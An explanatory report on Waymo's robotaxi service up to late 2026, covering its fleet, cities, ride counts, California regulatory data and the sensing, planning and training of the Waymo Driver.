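# Waymo at 4,000 robotaxis and half a million rides a week

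## Waymo and its robotaxi service up to September 2026

Waymo is an American company that carries paying passengers in cars with no human driver. In September 2026 it had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and was giving about half a million paid rides a week. It plans to open in Munich towards the end of 2027. Much of its growth now depends on a minivan built in China by Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Waymo pays US import duty of more than 100% on the minivan. The round numbers are less certain than they look. *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026), for example, bases its fleet total of about 4,000 as of May on US safety filings, and other counts of both cars and cities differ.

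Alphabet, Google's parent company, controls Waymo, though outside investors hold a share. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Waymo but includes it with other businesses in a segment called Other Bets. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Other Bets lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is a loss of about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue across the whole segment.

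### Robotaxis, Level 4 and the Waymo Driver

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver in it. Wayve, a British company, holds licences for 15 self-driving private hire cars in London, but these are not robotaxis because they have a safety driver on board, no matter how rarely that driver touches the wheel.

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, that person may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over. If it meets something it cannot handle, it has to bring itself to a safe stop. It works only in set places and conditions, while a Level 5 car would drive anywhere a person could. Waymo's cars are Level 4. The level describes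 how the car and the human divide the work, not how well the car drives.

Waymo's product is the Waymo Driver, the sensors, computer and software that it fits to other companies' vehicles. In September 2026 most of its fleet were Jaguar I-Paces, an electric model that is no longer made. The Zeekr minivan, which Waymo calls the Ojai, uses the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver and carries four passengers. In July 2026 Waymo was still testing a third vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board.

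For the public, the "set places" of Level 4 are a service area, the mapped part of a city where anyone with access can book a ride. A trip has to start and end inside it. The Las Vegas service area covers about 24 square miles, while the one in the San Francisco region covers more than 860 square kilometres (about 330 square miles), according to Bloomberg figures reproduced in German in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The same figures show more than 2,600 cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix combined, and a few dozen each in some of the newest cities.

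### A ride from booking to drop-off

Most passengers book through Waymo's app, at any hour. In Austin and Atlanta they book through Uber, and in Nashville they have also been able to use Lyft since late August 2026. The passenger enters a destination, sees a price and a waiting time, and confirms. The car drives to a spot where it can stop, which may be a short walk away.

The passenger unlocks the car with the phone, gets in, fastens the seat belt and presses a button to start the ride. Screens show the route and the surrounding traffic that the sensors detect. The passenger can tell the car to pull over early, or call a support agent if there is a problem. At the destination, the car finds a place to stop, the passenger gets out, and the app charges the fare.

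The Ojai changes the cabin more than the procedure. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026), a May post announcing the first public trips in the minivan, describes doors that open like a lift's, a low step, a flat floor and three large screens. Waymo employees had already been riding in the minivan for months.

Some people, including blind people with guide dogs and teenagers, have a particular reason to want a car without a driver. Julia Cardenas, who heads the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, said that with ordinary ride-hailing she never knows whether a driver will turn away her guide dog. Her complaint is concrete, but Waymo chose it for a launch announcement, so it isn't a neutral survey of riders. In September 2026 Waymo extended accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds, first offered in Phoenix, to Nashville. A parent or guardian has to link the account to their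 own.

### From a Google project to half a million rides a week

Google started a research project on self-driving cars in 2009, and Alphabet made it a separate company named Waymo in December 2016. Waymo launched its first commercial service in December 2018 in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and dry weather. At first, an employee sat behind the wheel on most trips. Waymo opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020.

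San Francisco was harder to drive in and took longer to open. In August 2023, California's regulator allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city. Waymo dropped its waiting list there in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. By then it had spent about a year admitting Los Angeles riders in stages and had given hundreds of thousands of paid trips in the city (Waymo, 2024). Anyone could now ride across nearly 80 square miles of Los Angeles County.

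The weekly number of rides is the figure that Waymo and Alphabet have published most regularly, usually as a round threshold that the service had just passed:

| Date of the figure | Rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 10,000 |
| May 2024 | over 50,000 |
| August 2024 | over 100,000 |
| October 2024 | over 150,000 |
| February 2025 | over 200,000 |
| April 2025 | over 250,000 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 |
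| By July 2026 | about 500,000 |

The last row has the weakest source, a News18a report that put the figure at around 500,000 paid rides "earlier this year". Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) supports it with a figure of more than half a million.

Waymo's weekly rides grew fastest in percentage terms between May 2024 and April 2025, when they rose fivefold. The next doubling took about a year. Waymo had planned for much faster growth. *Waymo's robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*, a TechCrunch article from November 2025, gave the company's target as one million rides a week by the end of 2026. In late August 2026, Waymo still reported "hundreds of thousands" of rides a week. The published figure was a little over half the target in November, so Waymo will very probably miss it.

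The number of cities rose faster than the number of rides. Waymo began 2026 in five cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Miami joined in January. On February 24 the company opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing the total to ten. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) described this as its first opening in several cities at once. Nashville became the eleventh on April 7, according to Waymo's list of launches. Quartz (2026) listed the same eleven cities in July.

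### How a city opens, and the four that opened in September 2026

Waymo opens a city in stages. Employees first drive the cars by hand to map the streets in detail. Next, the Waymo Driver takes over with a trained specialist behind the wheel. The specialist then leaves, and for some weeks only employees ride. After that, Waymo invites members of the public who have signed up in the app, in batches. In the last stage, anyone can download the app and book. News reports of a "launch" can refer to any of the last three stages, which is one reason the service sometimes seems to launch twice in the same city.

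Waymo opened its Las Vegas service to the public in September 2026. It had named the city, along with San Diego and Detroit, in its November 2025 expansion announcement. On July 8, 2026, Waymo said it was about to remove the specialists from its cars in Las Vegas, San Diego, Denver and Tampa. Some headlines treated this as the start of the service, but the rides were for employees only.

Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened first, on September 1. Waymo said they brought its total to 14 cities and that tens of thousands of people had signed up in each of the three (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Few of them could ride that day. In Denver, Waymo began with selected users of the app and planned to add others on a rolling basis, a company spokesperson told Prentzel (*Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, 2026).

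Las Vegas followed on September 14 as Waymo's 15th city and its first in Nevada, though *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) counts it as the 16th metropolitan area. The service area runs from Boulder Junction along the Las Vegas Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from the edge of Spring Valley to Winchester. More than 100,000 people had registered interest, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). Waymo started with a few dozen cars, so most of them could not have expected an early invitation.

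Las Vegas differed from Waymo's older markets in two ways. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, was already competing there, having begun charging for rides the month before. Waymo's fleet there also consisted mostly of Ojais, the minivans replacing its main car, the Jaguar, which is out of production. Popa counted Las Vegas, Denver and San Diego as the first cities where the Ojai outnumbered the Jaguar.

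The time between the first invitations and general access has varied a good deal, as the dates for the eight cities that opened in February and September show:

| City | First public riders | Open to anyone | Weeks between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando | February 24 | April 15 | 7 |
| Dallas | February 24 | August 4 | 23 |
| Houston | February 24 | August 20 | 25 |
| San Antonio | February 24 | October 14 | 33 |
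| San Diego | September 1 | October 14 | 6 |
| Tampa | September 1 | October 14 | 6 |
| Denver | September 1 | not announced by October 30 | – |
| Las Vegas | September 14 | not announced by October 30 | – |

Waymo moved quickly from invitation-only rides to service for everyone in San Diego and Tampa. Orlando had taken only a week longer in the spring, but San Antonio, which started on the same day as Orlando, took almost eight months. The invitation stage can also involve many riders. Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston before it opened either city to everyone.

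### Since Las Vegas

Between the Las Vegas opening and the end of October 2026, Waymo expanded service in its existing cities but did not announce a 16th US city. On October 21 it began taking passengers to and from Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas, again for existing riders first. On October 27 it said it would add nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is a large addition for a service that covered about 1,400 square miles in 11 cities in May. The Los Angeles extension reached Torrance, on the coast to the south, and the San Diego extension reached La Jolla.

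Waymo also expanded its plans abroad, announcing on August 25 that it would come to Munich. That project was at its first stage in the autumn. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) said that staff would start by driving the cars manually through the city, and that mapping and supervised tests would follow before any public service. Waymo then announced plans for Singapore, Toronto and Madrid, with the first riders in Toronto due in 2028. These dates are targets and can slip. Waymo had planned to start a commercial service in London in September 2026, but in the middle of that month no company had permission to sell driverless rides to the public there.

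## What the counts of cars, cities and rides measure

Waymo publishes two of its three headline figures, the 15 cities and the half a million paid rides a week. The third, about 4,000 cars, comes from safety filings and the press. Only the rides have a regular outside check, and only in California, where the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger service, requires Waymo to report its trips every quarter. The California figures fit Waymo's claim. They also suggest that the weekly total fell below half a million for part of the summer.

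### Cars

The most detailed count of cars dates from September 1, 2026, when Bloomberg broke the fleet down by region. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, reproduced the figures on a blog about self-driving cars and gave Waymo as their source:

| Region | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
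| Austin (through Uber) | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta (through Uber) | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

Nearly every entry in the table is a minimum. The ten regions with a count have at least 3,600 cars in total, and Herger's total of at least 3,800 allows about 50 for each of the other four. Las Vegas opened two weeks later with a few dozen more. The table is therefore consistent with the usual figure of 4,000 but doesn't confirm it. The density of cars varied widely. Los Angeles had seven or eight per square mile of service area, while Phoenix had fewer than two.

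Neither Bloomberg's table nor the press reports define "fleet". A company can own cars that carry no riders for a week because they are being repaired, mapping a new city or waiting for sensors. Bloomberg's table covers only regions with public service, so it leaves out cars that Waymo keeps elsewhere for tests. On September 1, these included cars already on the road in Las Vegas.

The figure of 4,000 in the May safety filings covers vehicles in domestic service across both the fifth and sixth generations of the Waymo Driver, according to Quartz, citing CNBC. In May, Waymo was only starting to offer free rides in the sixth-generation Ojai to selected people in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Waymo, 2026), so at least some of the 4,000 were earning no fares. By the time Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in those three markets, its commercial fleet had about 300 of them, according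 to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

Waymo's Ojai minivans carried passengers in California for free for much of the summer. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California* (2026) explained in July that Waymo could not yet charge for them because the CPUC had delayed its decision. Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the commission, signed the letter that settled the matter on August 14. Until then, the minivans carried the public without a driver but were not robotaxis in the strict sense, because nobody was paying.

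The CPUC could settle how many cars are active in California, but unlike Texas, it publishes no current list, as Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting* points out. Platform Aeronaut, a website that collects robotaxi filings, counts the vehicle identification numbers still visible in them and found 87 for Waymo in the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg's table has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles alone, so the visible numbers don't show the size of the fleet.

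The total also barely changed between May and October, even though Waymo was adding minivans and opened in four cities in September. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cited a report by the news site Semafor that still put it at roughly 4,000 in mid-October, and Herger gave a range of 4,000 to 4,500 the same week. The 4,000 is probably a loose figure for cars fitted with the Waymo Driver, rounded enough to hide a few hundred additions. It is not a count of the cars taking passengers on a given day.

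### Cities

Waymo's own count of cities rose from 14 to 15 with Las Vegas, and Hong still found 15 on the company's map at the end of October. Most of the other totals come from Herger's blog. On September 1 Herger first gave 13 metropolitan areas, then printed Bloomberg's table of 14, and then said there were "actually 15" with San José. Two weeks later Herger counted Las Vegas as the 16th. By October 20 the blog was back to 15, in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

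San José accounts for the two higher totals. It is a large city at the southern end of the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo includes it in the San Francisco region. Counting it separately gives 15 cities on September 1 and 16 with Las Vegas. The same rule would add Torrance, in the Los Angeles service area, and then other municipalities around Phoenix and San Francisco, so Waymo's practice of counting each region once is easier to keep consistent.

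The total of 13 is harder to explain, but it may exclude San Antonio. TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026) reported in May that Waymo had paused operations there and in Atlanta because of flooding, and leaving out one suspended city would give 13 instead of 14. But Herger didn't give this reason, and the table in the same post has a row for San Antonio, so the total may just be a miscount.

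The total is the same whether a source counts "cities" or "metropolitan areas". In its February funding announcement, Waymo (2026) referred to six metropolitan areas, all of which it elsewhere calls cities. Both terms can mislead readers about how much ground the service covers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) discusses a common criticism that the robotaxis do not cover the whole of each city, let alone its suburbs. A "city" in the count can mean 350 square miles, as in Phoenix, or 50, as in Tampa, and it can be a place where only invited riders can book.

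Waymo's reports to the CPUC describe its territory by county and census tract, a small area used for population statistics. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the list for the third quarter of 2026 had 6,298 tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. These are the 18 counties where the CPUC's August decision allowed Waymo to operate, and they include Sacramento, which is not among Waymo's 15 cities. Hubbard called the list "a statement of intent more than a measure of growth". Waymo redacts the number of trips in each tract, so nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell from the list where the cars went.

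### Paid rides and reported trips

Waymo first gave the half-million figure in a post on X in late March 2026. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, by Oh, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported it within days. The published number barely changed after that. The Miami Herald still gave it as 500,000 in May, and in November it was no more precise than "more than half a million", although the number of cities grew from 10 to 15 over the same months.

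These figures are round thresholds, and a later one is sometimes lower than an earlier one. In a January filing to the CPUC, Waymo reported more than 450,000 weekly trips. In its February funding announcement, it reported more than 400,000. Both can be true, but charting them as measurements would show a fall in ridership that may never have happened. The January filing has the clearest description of what Waymo counts, which is trips by paying members of the public that are "rider only", meaning no Waymo specialist is in the car.

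The CPUC's count is close to this, but it covers only completed trips, so it leaves out requests that Waymo could not fulfil, which made up 4% to 5% of the total in late 2025. It also includes some free rides. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a compilation of the filings, shows that passengers paid a fare on 95.5% of trips in the last quarter of 2025. Trips by members of the public riding as guests of Waymo employees count too. According to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, Waymo had to correct its reports for part of 2022 because it had left these trips out.

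Counting free rides can make a milestone appear to come early. Donnelly, a blogger who follows cities and transport, wrote that Waymo reached a million paid driverless rides in California in September 2025. Waymo reported 1,016,546 trips for that month, but about 973,000 of them were paid if the quarter's fare-paying share of 95.7% applied. On that estimate, Waymo would have passed a million paid rides in October.

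A ride can carry more than one passenger. In June 2026 Waymo reported about 1.35 million trips in California with 2.14 million passengers, an average of 1.6 per trip. But the passenger count is less reliable than the trip count. Between March and April 2026, trips rose by 4% and passengers by 29%. It is unlikely that people began sharing cars so suddenly, so Waymo probably changed how it counted or reported passengers.

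### The California figures for 2026

The CPUC's data allow a monthly series, with January to June as compiled by Platform Aeronaut and July to September as reported by Hubbard. The weekly figure is the month's daily average multiplied by seven:

| Month in 2026 | Trips in California | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,322,995 | 299,000 |
| February | 1,220,485 | 305,000 |
| March | 1,363,071 | 308,000 |
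| April | 1,416,158 | 330,400 |
| May | 1,454,991 | 329,000 |
| June | 1,348,926 | 315,000 |
| July and August | about 2.55 million | 288,000 |
| September | 1,528,823 | 357,000 |

April had the highest weekly rate of trips that spring, although May had more trips in total because it is a day longer. The rate then fell by about 13% to its summer low. The drop coincided with a pause in freeway driving that Waymo lifted at the end of July, and Hubbard thought the pause was a likely cause. In September the rate rose 24% to a record.

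That record is less impressive compared with the spring than with the summer. Hubbard put September 50% above the same month of 2025 but only 8% above April. There were 4.08 million trips in the third quarter, 3% fewer than in the second. Growth in California had clearly slowed, and one good month after a poor summer is not enough to show that it has picked up again.

The figures for January to June are also slightly too low, because Waymo reports under separate CPUC programs for pilots and commercial deployment and redacts some of the pilot trips. The missing part is probably small, since the pilot files for the second quarter had about 112,000 rows of data of all kinds, compared with 9.9 million in the deployment files.

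### Reconciling California with the national figure

Waymo said it gave 15 million rides in 2025. The CPUC's monthly figures for that year add up to about 10.5 million, so California accounted for about 70% of the national total. If that share was the same in September 2026, California's 357,000 weekly trips imply about 510,000 nationwide. The true total was probably higher, because most of the cities that opened in 2026 are in other states, which should have reduced California's share.

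The March announcement gives a second way to estimate the national total. California averaged 308,000 trips a week in March and 330,000 in April. If Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week nationally around the end of March, the other states accounted for between 170,000 and 190,000 of them. If those states had not grown by September, the national total would then have been roughly 530,000 to 550,000. Removing unpaid trips from the California figures changes this estimate by only a few thousand, because it lowers the spring and autumn figures by similar amounts.

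Both estimates support "more than half a million". But the second also puts July and August at about 460,000 to 480,000 rides a week, unless ridership in the other states grew enough to offset California's decline. A dip would explain why Waymo said only "hundreds of thousands" in late August. Waymo did reach half a million rides a week in spring and again in autumn, but its announcements gave no sign of a dip in between.

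### Why 4 million rides a month is too high

In a post of September 1, Herger estimated that Waymo gives around 4 million rides a month. That is more than 900,000 a week, nearly twice Waymo's own figure. Herger scaled up from figures for the San Francisco Bay Area of 1.4 million rides a month and just under a third of Waymo's cars. If the estimate were right, Waymo would be close to its target of a million rides a week and would have no reason not to announce it.

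The error is in the 1.4 million figure. Waymo made 1,416,158 trips across California in April, and its statewide total did not reach 1.5 million in any month before September. Herger seems to have mistaken a statewide total, which includes Los Angeles, for the Bay Area total. The calculation then divides the trips of more than 2,100 cars by the Bay Area's share of the fleet, 1,200 cars.

With the right pairing, San Francisco and Los Angeles have about 55% of the 3,800 cars in Bloomberg's table. Dividing 1.4 million by 55% gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or just under 600,000 a week, which is still somewhat above the other estimates. The calculation assumes that a car in Houston or Orlando is as busy as one in San Francisco, but California's 70% share of rides in 2025 suggests it isn't. It also combines rides from April with cars from September.

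### Waymo beside Uber, Lyft and the other robotaxi companies

Even in California, Waymo is small next to ordinary ride-hailing. Donnelly, citing the CPUC, estimated that Uber and Lyft together provide 300 to 320 million trips a year in the state, or about 25 to 27 million a month. Waymo's record month of 1.53 million trips was about 6% of that.

Waymo's share of rides nationwide is far smaller. California has about 12% of the US population. If its residents use Uber and Lyft as much as other Americans do, the two companies give about 50 million rides a week nationwide, and Waymo's half-million is about 1% of that. Californians may well use them more than average, which would make Waymo's share a little higher, but still in the low single digits.

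Waymo is far ahead of other robotaxi companies in the United States. It was the only company to report under the CPUC's deployment program in the second quarter of 2026. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* makes the same point, though the 100% depends on what counts as a robotaxi. Tesla also carries passengers in California, but under the kind of permit a limousine company holds. Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director, said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state. Tesla's California rides therefore do not appear in the robotaxi data.

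Zoox does report to the CPUC, as a participant in the pilot program, but its rides in San Francisco were still free in August, when it began charging in Las Vegas. *Robotaxi tracker* (2026), an anonymous page from mid-May, gives a figure of more than 350,000 Zoox riders since the company launched in Las Vegas in 2025. That figure counts people over many months, none of whom had paid, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's half a million paid rides a week.

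The same page describes Tesla's robotaxi operation as growing from fewer than 40 vehicles to more than 70 Cybercabs, its purpose-built two-seaters, at the company's Texas factory. Cars at the factory are not yet in service, so the count may overstate how many cars passengers could book. The page is a weak source, but Waymo has thousands of cars, so a moderate error would still leave Tesla's fleet far smaller.

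The American filings do not cover Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Ranking it fairly against Waymo would require a count of its paid rides with no employee in the car.

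## How the car drives without a driver

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 13 metres in a second. In that second, the Waymo Driver senses its surroundings, locates the car on its map, recognises and tracks other road users, predicts what they will do, chooses a path and checks it. A computer inside the car repeats this cycle continuously. Remote staff can respond to a query from the car, but they do not drive it. Waymo keeps its production software private, so most of what outsiders know about the cycle comes from the company's posts, papers and talks.

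### Sensing

The Ojai has far fewer sensors than the I-Pace. Electrek puts the cut at 42%, which works out as 23 sensors instead of 40, leaving out the microphones:

| Sensor | I-Pace (fifth generation) | Ojai (sixth generation) | What it is best at | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 29 | 13 | colour, text, traffic lights | darkness, glare, dirt on the lens |
| Lidar | 5 | 4 | distance and shape, day or night | cannot read colours; spray and shiny signs can distort it |
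| Radar | 6 | 6 | distance and speed in rain, fog and snow | coarser detail |
| Microphone | several | several | sirens, and where they come from | wind noise |

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture made of points. According to Waymo (2020), the I-Pace has one lidar on the roof that covers the full circle to more than 300 metres, and four short-range units around the sides for nearby objects. Its long-range cameras can pick out a pedestrian or a stop sign more than 500 metres away, which is about 17 seconds of driving at 65 miles an hour. Other cameras are placed to see past a truck that blocks the view ahead.

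Radar measures an object's speed directly, without comparing one picture with the next. Ordinary car radars track moving objects well, but Waymo's has finer resolution, so it can also detect a vehicle that is stopped or barely moving.

Waymo could drop more than half the cameras because the new ones are sharper. Each has 17 megapixels, and covering the same view with 5- or 8-megapixel sensors would have required more cameras (Waymo, 2026). The company also redesigned the lidar to cope better with road spray and highly reflective signs. The sensors' overlapping fields of view reach up to 500 metres, and Waymo can change some parts, such as the sensor-cleaning equipment, to suit a climate (Waymo, 2024).

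The overlap is most useful when one kind of sensor works poorly. In the dark, lidar provides its own light. If low sun shines straight into a camera, lidar still gives the shape and distance of the car ahead, and radar gives its speed. Heavy rain or fog reduces the range of the cameras and, to a lesser degree, the lidar, but radar keeps working. Snow can block a sensor altogether, so many of the Ojai's sensor housings have heaters and can clean themselves, a Waymo manager told The Colorado Sun (2026).

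Lidar and radar cannot fully back up the cameras, because neither can tell a red light from a green one. If one camera is blinded, only another camera can read the light. That is one reason Waymo works so hard on cameras that can handle glare and deep shadow in the same picture.

### The computer and its new chip

The sensors produce more raw data than the driving models can use directly. In August 2026, Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) introduced a 5-nanometre chip that the company designed to process this data. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* describes the chip as a front end that prepares sensor data for the driving system and does not decide what the car does, though some coverage treated it as the brain of the car.

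Waymo's engineers explained the chip at the Hot Chips conference later that month, in a talk that ServeTheHome covered live in *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The chip starts processing a camera image before the camera has finished reading it out. It combines successive frames to remove noise from night images, then extracts the parts that the models need. Its graphics processors do the radar and lidar calculations. Its neural-network cores then turn the signals into a form that the driving models can combine.

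These cores run long, fixed sequences of instructions without branches, so the time each step takes is predictable. In a car, predictable timing can matter more than a high average speed, because an occasional delay may come when the car has to react quickly.

Waymo's post gives a speed of more than 1,000 trillion operations a second for "these ASICs", meaning its custom chips, while the conference talk gave 160 trillion for calculations with 8-bit whole numbers. The figures would agree if a car had at least seven of the chips, or if the larger figure included other kinds of arithmetic or other parts of the chip. The post does not specify what its figure includes. The Next Web objected to Bloomberg's comparison of Waymo's chip with Nvidia's driving systems, because those are complete platforms and Waymo's chip does one job. Waymo still buys from both Nvidia and AMD.

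The computer has two halves that normally share the work, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. A Level 4 car needs a backup like this because there is no driver to take the wheel while the computer restarts.

### From sensor data to a path

Satellite navigation can be off by several metres between tall buildings, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The Waymo Driver therefore finds its precise position by matching live sensor data against a detailed map, as Automotive Dive described. The map also shows the road layout beyond a bend or under snow. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the map to memory and says the system treats it as one more input alongside the sensors. The car has to obey a temporary stop sign even though the sign is not on the map.

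A neural network that Waymo calls the Sensor Fusion Encoder merges the camera, lidar and radar data over time. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two kinds of output from this network. One is a structured list of objects and their attributes, such as a cyclist and the cyclist's lane. The other is embeddings, long strings of numbers that can hold details the list has no entry for, perhaps the way someone on the pavement is leaning.

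A second, slower network interprets unusual scenes from camera images. It is a vision-language model, trained to connect pictures with words, and Waymo built it using Google's Gemini. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a system that checks only for free space would drive past. The slower network can add a signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo says such models are too slow and too weak at judging space to control the car, so the fast network handles moment-to-moment driving.

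Both networks feed a third, the World Decoder, which predicts how other road users will move and generates possible paths for the car. These tasks depend on each other because, for example, whether another driver lets the robotaxi merge depends partly on what the robotaxi does. A system that predicted first and planned afterwards would not account for that.

Before the car follows a path, a separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but outsiders can't easily judge how independent it is. The World Decoder, which proposes the paths, also produces some of the signals used to check them. If the first network failed to detect an object, the validation layer would catch the error only if it had another way to detect the object. The layer also uses AI, so it is more than a fixed list of rules.

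This design is a compromise between two older ones. In a modular system, engineers build separate programs for detecting pedestrians, reading lights, planning and so on. Each program is easy to inspect, but details get lost between them. A pure end-to-end system uses one network from camera image to steering command, which loses less detail but makes mistakes hard to trace. Waymo trains its networks together, so that an error in the final path can be used to correct even the earliest stage, but it keeps the list of objects that engineers and the validation layer can inspect. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, defended the extra checks by saying that even the largest AI models still hallucinate and that a car on the road can't refresh and try again.

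### Training the driver

The networks in the car are small versions of much larger ones. Waymo adapts what it calls the Waymo Foundation Model into three large "teacher" models. One drives, one simulates traffic, and one, the Critic, judges the driving. The teachers are too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their output.

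Training then runs in two loops. In the first, the driving model tries out actions in simulation and receives rewards or penalties, a method known as reinforcement learning. In the second, the Critic searches trips recorded on the road for poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains on them, and the simulator tests the result before a new version goes out to the fleet. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving for training, but by the end of 2025 it had far more miles driven by the system itself.

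Waymo's August post says that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". Even a good Critic does not remove that risk, because the Critic and the simulator come from the same foundation model as the driver. If the foundation model handles a kind of scene badly, all three could share the weakness. Real trips, rider complaints and engineers' reviews protect better against this, since none of them starts from that model.

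### The scaling study

Language models improve in a fairly regular way as developers use more computing power to train them. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested whether the same is true of driving. They used 447,000 hours of driving over 5.6 million miles, all of it by human drivers in Waymo's cars. The average speed was about 12.5 miles an hour, so much of the driving must have been in slow city traffic.

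The model takes five seconds of history, including the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. Each prediction is a series of small steps chosen from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model produces words. Every step depends on what all eight have done so far, so the model can represent a driver slowing because a pedestrian has stepped out.

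The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on seven budgets of computing power. For each budget they found the size of model that predicted best. The prediction error L fell with computing power C roughly as

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that the error approaches but does not cross. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best amount of data as C^0.44. With ten times the computing power, one would therefore want a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples.

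For the same amount of training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. A smaller model can respond faster, which is useful in a car, but the driving model also needs more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to see a lot of it to learn the uncommon manoeuvres.

Better prediction does not guarantee better driving, because a driver's small errors can build up. The team therefore adapted the models to follow a route and ran them in simulated scenes of 30 seconds. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the program gave each one a score:

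score = average distance from the other paths − α × (progress along the route above the average)

The car took the path with the lowest score. This was in effect the path closest to the consensus, with a preference for making progress along the route that the researchers set through α. The car followed that path for a tenth of a second and then planned again. Failures fell as the computing power used in training rose.

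That result is encouraging, but the study counted a scene as failed if the model caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. A car that waited sensibly where the human had pushed through could fail, so the test measured likeness to human drivers as much as safety. The researchers also caution that their budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a law for driving performance. The floor in the formula may be a real limit on how predictable traffic is, or it may come from the limited data and the simplified description of each scene.

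### Simulating events the cars have rarely met

Waymo relies on closed-loop simulation, in which simulated road users react to the robotaxi. In the simplest kind of simulation, engineers replay a recorded trip, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the robotaxi does. A van following the robotaxi would therefore drive through it if the robotaxi braked earlier than it did on the recorded trip.

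In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that can also invent scenes (Waymo, 2026). It uses Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge and varied set of videos to generate places a user can move through. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data along with camera images. Because of the original video training, the simulator can simulate events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Published examples include a tornado, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

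Engineers can control a simulated scene in three ways. They can give the car different driving commands, to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe a change, such as snow or dusk, in words. The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded there.

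Older methods rebuild a scene from recorded images and fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded what it would see there. The World Model generates a plausible version of the missing view. For a rare event, though, engineers may have no real recording to compare with the generated lidar data, and Waymo's post includes demonstrations but no measurements of how closely generated data matches real data.

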